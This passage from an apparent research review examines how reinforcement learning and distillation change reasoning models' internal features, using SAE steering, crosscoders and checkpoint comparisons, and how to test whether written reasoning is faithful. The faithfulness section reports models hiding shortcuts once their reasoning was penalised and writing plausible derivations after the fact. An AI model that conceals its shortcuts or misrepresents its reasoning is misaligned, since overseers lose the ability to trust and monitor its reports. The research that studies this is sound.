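Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features, and that the model compensates for a disrupted chain of thought by writing more. The damage is severe, but the extra length could explain many of the results in the table. A boxed answer normally comes at the end, so a model that never finishes its chain of thought won't produce one. It also won't write the final solution, which usually contains a lot of LaTeX.

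The drop in the share of distinct words is, on its own, weak evidence of repetition, because this share falls in any long text as common words recur. An output 5.5 times as long with a share 63% lower still contains about twice as many different words as the original.

The choice of features is a bigger problem. Very active features in TopK SAEs on Qwen models may mainly help reconstruct the first principal component, so removing them could disrupt almost anything the model does. Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with other features of similar total activation, so the experiment can't show that the damage is specific to reasoning features.

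### Two observations from R1

Goodfire steered the full 671-billion-parameter R1 at layer 37 of 61. R1 is the only very large RL-trained model among these studies. Goodfire's researchers noticed two effects they hadn't seen in models without reasoning training, but they describe both as early observations they haven't studied systematically.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training traces that the model treats them as part of the prompt. R1 has attention sinks near the end of the phrase, which fits this hypothesis because Goodfire normally sees them at the start of a response.

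If the edit continued after the opening, it would have steered the later tokens even if it had no effect on the opening itself. The failure would then mean that editing the opening interfered with the later steering, perhaps by disturbing the sinks. Comparing a run that edits only the opening with one that edits only the later tokens would test this.

The second effect appeared when Goodfire made the edit too strong. In most models, the output then centres on the steered concept before becoming incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour, and became incoherent only when the researchers raised the strength further. Goodfire's examples include a feature for answering quickly, tested on a question about the meaning of life, and a feature for division, tested on a multiplication problem.

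Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are too disturbed and corrects course. Its researchers suggest that training may have rewarded this sensitivity, since reasoning models often have to detect when an approach isn't working. If so, steering to suppress an unwanted behaviour could fail in ways that are hard to predict.

A less striking possibility is that the remaining 24 layers respond strongly to a moderate amount of a direction and weakly to an extreme amount, without any process that detects a disturbance. A first check would be to keep the text fixed, raise the strength step by step and record the next-token probabilities. If the effect on those probabilities rises and then falls, it can occur without R1 writing anything corrective. Running the same test on R1's base model would show whether reasoning training contributes to the effect.

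### More reflection is not better reasoning

Steering experiments often count reflective words or the tokens in a trace, because both are easy to measure and respond strongly to steering, but neither count measures reasoning ability. In Galichin and colleagues' table, the feature with the best AIME score slightly shortened traces on all three benchmarks, while feature 16778 lengthened MATH-500 traces by 20.5% and raised the score by only 0.8 points. In their main example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Steering lengthened the trace from about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens without changing the answer.

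Experiments that directly suppress the words have had conflicting results. When Galichin and colleagues banned ten of them, their model lost much of its accuracy on AIME 2024. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* lowered the scores of eight words, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", in the distilled 1.5B model, and accuracy hardly fell at five levels of difficulty while responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also found that suppressing such words shortened traces without an overall loss of performance. The experiments used different word lists, models and problems, and banning a word is a stronger intervention than lowering its score.

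A better measure of rechecking would be how much more often the model challenges wrong lines than correct ones. Suppose the researcher gives the model traces with mistakes planted in some lines. Without steering, it challenges 40% of the wrong lines and 10% of the correct ones. With steering, it challenges 60% and 30%. It catches more mistakes, but the gap is still 30 points, so steering has mostly made it more willing to object. If the figures with steering were 60% and 10%, its checks would have become more accurate.

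### Controls

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so the edit needs comparison with random vectors of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may have little effect for reasons unrelated to meaning. Other decoder directions from the same SAE, scaled to the same length, are a harder test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) replaced the lower half of a top-ranked set of features with random picks from nearby ranks, and some of the mixed sets steered better than the original. This is a reason to include features that ranked slightly lower in the comparison.

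One comparison run should change only the scores of the words the feature affects. If the feature promotes "Wait", the run should raise that word's score until it appears as often as it does under steering. If removing the feature reduces reflection, the run should penalise the associated words until reflection falls by the same amount. Any remaining difference in accuracy is then harder to explain by word frequency. At the last layer, the comparison can copy all of the feature's score changes, including the rescaling. It should then reproduce the steered text exactly, so it serves as a check on the code.

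An experiment needs about 1,600 problems per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gain from 50% to 55% at the 5% significance level, if the two conditions use different problems. If both use the same problems and the edit changes the outcome on a fifth of them, about 620 are enough. Running 30 problems many times reduces the random variation from sampling the model's answers, but the result still describes only those 30 problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, and recommends comparing older with newer benchmarks and repeating experiments outside the Qwen family.

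The researcher should choose the layer, feature and strength on one set of problems, then test that combination once on another set. If the researcher picks the best of 46 features at the best of eight strengths, the result can be compared fairly only with the best of 46 random directions, also at the best of eight strengths.

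## Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning

Steering can show that a feature influences a model's reasoning, but not where the feature came from. Training may have created it, or may only have changed how the model uses a direction that the base model already had. To find out, researchers have to compare the trained model with its base, ideally on the same text, so that they don't mistake a difference in wording for a difference in features.

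### Fine-tuning one SAE in stages

Galichin and colleagues looked for the origin of their 46 approved features by training an SAE in stages. They first trained it on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with general web text, then fine-tuned it after changing the text, the model, or both in turn. Each round of fine-tuning used 30% as many tokens as the initial training. Fine-tuning tends to leave a direction in place unless changing it helps fit the new data, so a direction that first appears in one stage probably depends on what changed there.

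The original SAE came from layer 19 of the distilled model's 32 layers. A feature counted as present if its direction in that SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the new SAE. The table also gives the results for all 200 candidates from which the 46 came.

| Stage | Model | Text | 46 approved features | 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Base | General | 0% | 6% |
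| Text changed | Base | Reasoning | 4% | 17% |
| Model changed | Distilled | General | 0% | 9% |
| Both, text first | Distilled | Reasoning | 60% | 78% |
| Both, model first | Distilled | Reasoning | 51% | 73% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training. But they studied a distilled model, so their experiment tests the effect of imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

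The matching also favours the last two stages. The original SAE was trained on the distilled model's activations, and half of its training text was reasoning traces, so an SAE trained under similar conditions should match it more closely on almost any feature. The two stages with general text are less informative than they look, because an SAE trained on web pages will probably not learn a feature that is rarely active on them, whether or not the model has it.

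The fairest comparison is between the SAE from the stage that changed only the text and the SAE from the one that changed the model first. Both were trained on about 300 million tokens of reasoning text, but 4% of the features appeared in the first and 51% in the second. This suggests that the distilled model's activations differ from the base model's on the same kind of text. It is less clear whether the features are new. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so an existing feature would look new if training rotated its direction by 50°. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge this.

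Two easy checks would help. The first would put 46 features unrelated to reasoning, such as features for chemistry or French, from the original SAE through the same stages. If their share also jumps when the model changes, the jump has little to do with reasoning. The second would look for base-model features that are active at the same tokens as the 46 reasoning features, whatever their directions.

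### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by training a single dictionary on both models. The two models process the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at each token into one list of features. Each model then has its own decoder:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}x^{B}+W_{\text{enc}}^{T}x^{T}+b\big),\qquad \hat{x}^{B}=W_{\text{dec}}^{B}f+b^{B},\qquad \hat{x}^{T}=W_{\text{dec}}^{T}f+b^{T}$$

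$B$ stands for the base model and $T$ for the trained one. Every feature $i$ has two decoder directions, and their relative length shows which model it belongs to:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{T}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{T}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model has it.

Troitskii and colleagues sorted their "wait" features in this way at layer 15 of 32 in the distilled Llama model and its base. The two models shared many of the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and many of the 50 that most lowered it. None of the 50 that raised it were specific to the base model. Features specific to the distilled model were more common among those that lowered the probability than among those that raised it, so distillation may have added ways to suppress rechecking as well as ways to start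 it.

Troitskii and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on this sorting. One problem is shrinkage, which arises because their crosscoder used an L1 penalty that applies to both decoders. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units to the trained model's activation and 2 to the base model's, and the penalty weight is 5. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each contribution by 2.5, with a minimum of zero, which leaves 7.5 and 0. The feature then has $r=1$ and looks new, even though its original contribution to the base model was a fifth of its contribution to the trained model.

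Crosscoders can also miss features that are specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that a feature reduces the loss more if it helps to reconstruct both models, so training favours shared features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested this on 10 models, each fine-tuned for a known, narrow behaviour. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found a relevant feature in five of them, and in only four when it could use twice as many active features. A version designed to look for differences found one in all 10. If an ordinary crosscoder finds few features specific to a trained model, it may have missed some.

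Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that a reserved feature can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data with known features, this method found more of the true differences but usually also more false ones. Even if the two models were identical, the reserved parts could fill up with duplicates of the same features, so the existence of reserved features isn't evidence that training created new features.

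### Tool use and a single feature

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, applied this design to Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They ranked the features reserved for the trained model by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. Multiplying the strength of the top-ranked feature by 32 at layer 13 of 36 raised the share of 40 prompts on which the trained model named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With an ordinary crosscoder, a similar gain of 70 points required 33 features. A single feature also worked at seven of the nine layers they tried.

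The score seems to depend heavily on how readily the model starts a tool call. On a separate set of 100 prompts, the trained model named a suitable tool 19% of the time. When Shportko and colleagues replaced its activations with reconstructions from their 48 crosscoders, the rate rose to an average of 50%, even though a reconstruction can only lose information. In their main example, the prompt lists seven tools and the unsteered model replies that it doesn't know what the user wants. The steered model invents a user who wants to split a list and calls the right tool for that, which the scoring counts as a success.

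The feature they steered in that example is active on formatting markers around tool calls, so it may control the format of a call more than the choice of tool. The base model also improved, from 0% to 6.8%, when its own activations passed through the crosscoders. It named suitable tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an entirely new ability, and they didn't test how well the base model could use tools with a carefully written prompt.

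### Both kinds of training from one base model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed the largest source of confusion in this area by training the models themselves. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one version of each by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics data. They then used crosscoders to compare each trained model with its base.

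Most features were shared in every comparison. Imitation also led to many features with a relative length above 0.8, and some found only in the base model. Reinforcement learning led to very few of either. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with a Llama model. This is the most direct evidence so far that imitation adds features and reinforcement learning mostly doesn't, though ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small differences.

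Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders at five points during each run and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each point. With imitation, the lists overlapped heavily from early on. With reinforcement learning, consecutive lists hardly overlapped until late in training. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model keeps reorganising its features. But if few features stand out, most of the top 50 are nearly tied, and a little noise would change which features make the list. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint with different seeds would show how much of the turnover is noise.

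They then looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved scores on other subjects. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL-trained model on these questions in all five tests, which left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. Setting these features to zero in the RL-trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

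The choice of questions makes these results look better than they are. The base model starts with no correct answers on this set and the RL-trained model with no wrong ones, so any edit that changes their scores must move them in the expected direction. Each question has four options, so an edit that only made the base model switch to another option at random would correct a third of its answers. Several of the reported gains are close to a third, and some are smaller. A fairer test would use all the questions, including those the base model got right, and compare the edit with amplifying other features by the same amount.

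Other measurements agree with the crosscoder results. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token probabilities in Qwen2.5-32B after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning changed them substantially at few positions, while imitation did so at many more, throughout the response. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also changed fewer of the weights, and that only imitation substantially changed the output head (the unembedding matrix). A change to that matrix matters when studying later layers because a feature can then promote different words in the trained model even though its direction is the same as before.

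### One frozen dictionary across checkpoints

A researcher can apply a single frozen SAE to many checkpoints from training, not only the first and last. Each feature, such as feature 500, then refers to the same direction at every checkpoint, and only its activity can change.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared the model before and after reinforcement learning using a temporal SAE at layer 16. The researchers trained the SAE on the final checkpoint of a model trained on the full set of problems, then froze the SAE. They also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, counting a problem as hard if the model failed it in all eight attempts.

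A feature counted as specific to one difficulty level if its ReasonScore rose fairly steadily during training on that level (a rank correlation above 0.55 with the training step) and its gain was among the top 0.5%. On the other two levels, the correlation had to be below 0.30 and the gain at most half as large. Five features met these conditions for easy problems, four for medium and 35 for hard.

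The researchers describe the 35 features as qualitatively new, but the method can't establish that. The dictionary contains directions that were useful for reconstructing the activations of the final full-data model, so that model probably uses all 35 too. A direction that only the hard-problem model developed would have no entry of its own. A direction that the base model used and lost during training might also be missing, which makes training look as if it only adds features. And because the SAE fits the last checkpoint best, features may look weaker in earlier checkpoints only because the SAE reconstructs those less well.

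The features became more active near reasoning words, but a change in the model's wording can cause this. Training on hard problems strengthened features for filler words, the letters that label points in geometry, and LaTeX subscripts, among others. The model trained only on hard problems also scored lower on MATH-500, at 65.0% against 72.2% for the model trained on the full set. A large number of emerging features therefore does not indicate better reasoning here. It would help to shuffle the order of the checkpoints and count how many features still pass, because with ten checkpoints an unrelated feature would exceed a correlation of 0.55 about one time in 20.

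Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, removed the bias towards the final checkpoint by training one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its checkpoints. They measured drift, the change in a feature's average strength from the first checkpoint to the last:

$$\Delta_i=\bar{f}_i(\text{last})-\bar{f}_i(\text{first})$$

The study's main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. The analysis focused mainly on the 27th of the model's 28 layers, so it provides rare evidence about the final layers of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

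Only about ten features changed substantially over 13 checkpoints of GRPO. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, though part of the difference between layers may come from changes in lower layers. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that grew weaker were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text.

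Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the starting model at every token:

| Measure | Starting model | With added directions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The scores changed much less when answers were graded only for correctness, regardless of format. So this short training mostly improved whether the grader could find the answer. The depth of the edit fits this explanation. If layer 27 is the last layer, counting from zero, the edit can only make certain tokens more likely, and these are nearly the same for every problem.

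Longer training had a larger effect, with accuracy regardless of answer format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal sharply reduced accuracy, while removing matched formatting features or random ones barely lowered it. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain. The model may need to activate such features at the right moments, and adding them at a constant strength can't reproduce that timing.

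Du and colleagues trained the pooled SAE on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and then used it to interpret the tokens that followed. The SAE could therefore easily miss features that matter only in the middle of a calculation.

### Rebuilding the trained model from the base model

Venhoff and colleagues used an approach they call constructive model diffing. If the base model already has the abilities and only fails to use them at the right times, then triggering them at those times should make it reason about as well as the trained model.

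They first ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and marked every position where the two models ranked different next tokens highest. At each marked position, their sentence-level SAE assigned the reasoning model's state to one of 5 to 15 categories, such as recalling a formula. They then trained one steering direction per category for the base model, and a small network that sets how strongly to apply each direction. The training target was the reasoning model's next token.

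To solve a new problem, both models run side by side. Where they agree, the base model's token stands. Where they disagree, the SAE picks a category and the method adds the matching direction to the base model, at about 37% of its depth. The measure of success is the share of the gap that this closes:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{steered base}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

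The four RL-trained ORZ models averaged 76% recovery across three mathematics benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is included, and that model had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

Averaging also hides differences between the base models. Three of the nine comparisons start from Qwen2.5-32B, and the table gives their results on MATH500.

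| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL-trained | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The contrast is large even when the base model is the same. It also suggests that supervised training on reasoning traces changes the model in ways that later reinforcement learning doesn't undo. The same could be true of R1, which also had supervised stages.

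Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Their control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B show that the choice of steering categories, directions and positions matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the performance gap between the base and RL-trained models on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random lowered this to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the base model perform worse than it did unsteered. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model but made the smaller one worse, at −8%.

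But the signal for when to steer also carries information about the solution, because it comes from a trained model working on the same problem, given the same text so far. Suppose the text reads "17 × 6 =" and the base model is about to write 112, while the reasoning model gives 102 the highest probability. This disagreement identifies the mistake before the base model makes it, and the method steers at that position. The direction for "calculation" doesn't contain the number 102, but pushing the base model away from its first choice may be enough, because its second choice could well be correct.

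Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few directions, applied to a small share of the tokens, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. A rough count gives a much higher limit. With ORZ-32B, the method steered about 12% of the tokens and chose from 15 categories. In a 500-token response, the choice of which 60 tokens to steer can carry up to about 265 bits, and the choice of categories another 234, while a three-digit answer needs only 10. The method probably uses only a little of this capacity, and nothing suggests that it supplies the answers, but the count alone doesn't rule out substantial help from the reasoning model.

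A better control would have the base model write its second choice wherever the two models disagree, without any steering direction. If this recovered much of the gap, the directions would matter less than they seem to. A stronger test would remove the reasoning model and use a small classifier, trained on the base model's own activations, to decide when to steer and with which category. If the recovery stayed high, the base model would contain both the abilities and the information about when to use them, and the inference would be much better supported.

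Recovery may be low for distilled models because distillation installed new ways of reasoning, as Venhoff and colleagues suggest, or because it changed the style of writing so much that 15 directions can't reproduce it. The method had to steer 23% of the tokens for the distilled 32B model, about twice the share for ORZ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the limits of their steering directions could explain part of the difference.

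An even simpler intervention is to choose the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest, without a second model's help. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as its RL-trained version this way. The opening "Alright" has a similar effect in Qwen3. If the first tokens matter this much, part of the timing signal's effect may come from them, because they put the base model into a style of text where careful working is common. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests such an opening on hard competition problems, along with other explanations, including Venhoff and colleagues'. It describes the gain from reinforcement learning as a few decisions that the base model wouldn't make.

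### Whether the abilities are new

Researchers have also studied this question without looking inside the model, by sampling many answers from the base model. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This shows that it could already solve them, but the test is lenient. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and some of the successes could be lucky guesses.

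*Select and Improve* (2026) also suggests that reinforcement learning reuses existing abilities. In its experiments on mathematics, reinforcement learning led the model to select reasoning strategies it had learned in pretraining and improved those strategies, but no new ones appeared. Whether either effect occurred depended strongly on the pretraining data and the training problems. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and found that the large gains came from better use of cues in the prompt, without any strategic reasoning.

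Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) seem to make an even stronger case in *Resa*. They inserted a frozen SAE at layer 12 of 28 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tuned the model around it on questions and answers without reasoning traces, and kept over 97% of the performance of an RL-trained version. But they started from a distilled reasoning model, and the 97% is a share of the final score rather than of the improvement. If RL raised a model's score from 46% to 48%, a model with 97% of that final score would reach 46.6%, keeping less than a third of the gain.

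In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to combine steps, either by merging several consecutive steps into one or by doing independent steps together. It reused these combinations and learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

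The result carried over to Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. For example, if the trained model succeeded within 16 attempts half the time, and the starting model succeeded within 1,024 attempts a tenth of the time, their success rates per attempt would be about 4.2% and 0.01%, a roughly 400-fold difference. A change that large is hard to describe as the model merely using an old ability more often.

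### How far the findings fit together

The type of training explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Galichin and colleagues and Troitskii and colleagues found apparently new features in distilled models. Shi and colleagues compared models trained from the same base and found many new features after imitation but few after reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues' results differ between the two types of training in the same way. The finding that reasoning features are absent from the base model is therefore compatible with the finding that the base model can already reason, because the two findings mostly concern different kinds of model.

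A model can also learn a new strategy using old features. For example, it can learn to do two familiar steps at once without a new direction in its residual stream. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the procedures their models followed, which an SAE at one position isn't well suited to detect. The 35 features linked to hard problems are also consistent with the model using existing features differently, since they all came from a dictionary trained on a different model.

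It's harder to say how large the effect of timing is relative to that of format, or whether much longer training would add features. Most of the models were small, and many of the training runs were short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the change in the features strengthened by training happened within the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved later and more slowly. A comparison that stops early would find mostly formatting changes, even if longer training eventually created new features.

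### A design that could decide it

Shi and colleagues' experiment is the best starting point. An extended version could begin with one base model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and train it in three ways on the same problems:

- by reinforcement learning, long enough for accuracy to rise even when the grader ignores the format
- by imitating traces from a different model, such as R1
- by imitating correct traces from the new RL-trained model

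The third version matters because the usual comparison changes two things at once. Distilled models learn by imitation, and they learn from text that the base model would rarely write. The new features in distilled models come from the unfamiliar text if imitating the RL-trained model's traces adds few features, and from the training method if it adds many.

All four models, including the base, should process the same traces, and each model should write an equal share of them. At each of layers 8, 14, 20, 24, 27 and 28, the researcher would train one SAE on whole-trace activations pooled from every model and several checkpoints, and repeat the training with at least three seeds. The researcher would also train crosscoders at the same layers, as a second method with different biases. Results for the last layers should be reported separately because a change in format could dominate there while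 the middle layers showed something else.

Researchers also need to measure the comparison's error rates. Running the comparison on the base model and an exact copy would show how many "new" features appear when nothing has changed. Running it on the base model and a copy fine-tuned to use an invented symbol with a consistent meaning would show whether it can detect a feature that really is new.

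| Measurement | If training creates features | If training changes when the model uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activity on the same traces | Near zero, even on text where the trained model is active | Present, perhaps at different strengths or positions |
| Classifier on the base model's activations | Can't recover the state the feature stands for | Recovers it about as well as in the trained model |
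| Adding the direction to the base model at the right moments | Little benefit, because later layers can't use it | Recovers much of the gain |
| Steering with timing from the base model's own activations | Fails | Works, if the base model also has the cues for timing |

The first two rows are needed as well as the third, because a base model might respond to a direction that it never produces on its own. The researcher should fix the thresholds before looking at the results and report each layer separately. It's quite possible that reinforcement learning changes only the timing in the middle layers and mostly the format in the last ones, while a long enough run adds a few new features somewhere in between.

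## Testing whether the written reasoning matches the computation

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it describes how the model reached its answer. Even a complete list of the features that reinforcement learning changed wouldn't show how faithful the reasoning is, and rewards for correct answers don't directly encourage faithfulness. Suppose a model writes two responses with the same correct answer. In the first, it reaches the answer through the written steps, while in the second it settles on the answer immediately and then writes a plausible derivation. Both responses get the same reward and the same advantage, so training doesn't favor either. A reader may not be able to tell them apart either, because a derivation written afterwards can be entirely correct.

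The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but it took a larger share of them without saying so.

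### What rewards for answers do to the trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning traces change during reinforcement learning. They trained their main model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles, and rewarded only the final answer.

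Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model needs its trace. They cut the trace off after each token $k$, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. With $p_T$ as the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer has a probability of 20% for the first three quarters of a trace and 90% after that. The divergence between 20% and 90% is about 0.28 with natural logarithms, so CIR is 0.75 × 0.28, or 0.21. If the probability is 90% from the start, CIR is zero, because the trace made no difference to the answer.

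The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outside reader could get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the trace, then had GPT-4o-mini answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

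Accuracy improved with training, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about manipulating matrices, for example, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans that never showed an intermediate matrix.

Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points ahead. This is good evidence that the low scores reflect reasoning traces the model didn't need, not just a quirk of the measures.

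Two changes to the training raised CIR. Before reinforcement learning on eight tasks with scores near zero, the team fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 traces per setting, CIR ended near 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them, and accuracy was higher too. The second change, adding CIR or SR to the reward, raised both scores without lowering accuracy.

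The models were small, and most of the tasks were unlike competition mathematics, which often requires long working. CIR also rose on several mathematical tasks. The results therefore don't show that R1-Zero or the ORZ models write unnecessary traces, but they suggest comparing such models with ones that, like R1, had supervised training on traces before reinforcement learning.

A high CIR doesn't establish faithfulness either. Cutting a trace removes both its words and the token positions where the model could compute something the words don't describe. Replacing the removed part with filler of the same length would help separate the two effects. A trace can also be necessary and easy to follow but omit something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Finding such an omission requires evidence from outside the trace, and internal features are one possible source.

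### Swapping features between two prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein made an early attempt with SAEs (*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, 2026). They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, older general models without reasoning training, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They gave the models each problem both on its own and after three worked examples, and trained a separate SAE for each version on the last token's residual stream at layer 2.

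They then ran the plain version but replaced the strengths of a chosen set of features $S$ with those from the version with worked examples:

$$h_{\text{patch}}[S]=h_{\text{CoT}}[S],\qquad h_{\text{patch}}[\bar S]=h_{\text{noCoT}}[\bar S]$$

Here $h$ is the list of feature strengths and $\bar S$ contains every feature outside the set. The team used the SAE to turn the mixed list back into an activation, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

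In the larger model, swapping in the 20 features that differed most usually made the correct answer more likely. With the larger of two dictionaries, swapping in just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful, but only in a large enough model.

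The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the team had no trace to test for faithfulness. The features may only encode the format of the worked examples. The comparison between model sizes is also uneven, because layer 2 is a third of the way through the 6-layer model but only 6% of the way through the 32-layer one.

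The swap is also hard to interpret. If the strengths came from the two separate SAEs, as the description suggests, feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the other. In the larger model, swapping randomly chosen features often worked better than swapping the ones that differed most. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information is spread over many features. But the smaller dictionary for this model has 10,240 features, most of them inactive at any one position, so swapping 20 random ones should usually change very little. Part of the gain might come from replacing the activation with a reconstruction. Running the model with the reconstruction but no swap would show how much.

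### Removing what two runs share

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., September 2026) used one SAE for both runs, which avoided the problem of mismatched dictionaries. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma-2 models and two Qwen3 models on four sets of questions. None of these models learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

In one run, the model answered directly. In the other, it wrote a chain of thought and then answered. The team recorded which features were active at the answer position in each run, took the set $S_\cap$ that was active in both, and subtracted those features from the direct run:

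$$x'=x-\sum_{i\in S_\cap}f_i\,d_i,\qquad \Delta p=P(\hat y\mid x)-P(\hat y\mid x')$$

If the probability of the answer $\hat y$ falls from 90% to 30%, $\Delta p$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, because the answer depends on features that are also present after the chain of thought.

Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost none, even when the team matched the total size of the edit. The effect of removing shared features typically peaked in the mid-to-late layers, for example at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on a set of logic questions. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a result from a single layer could be misleading. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with a wider or sparser dictionary gave similar results.

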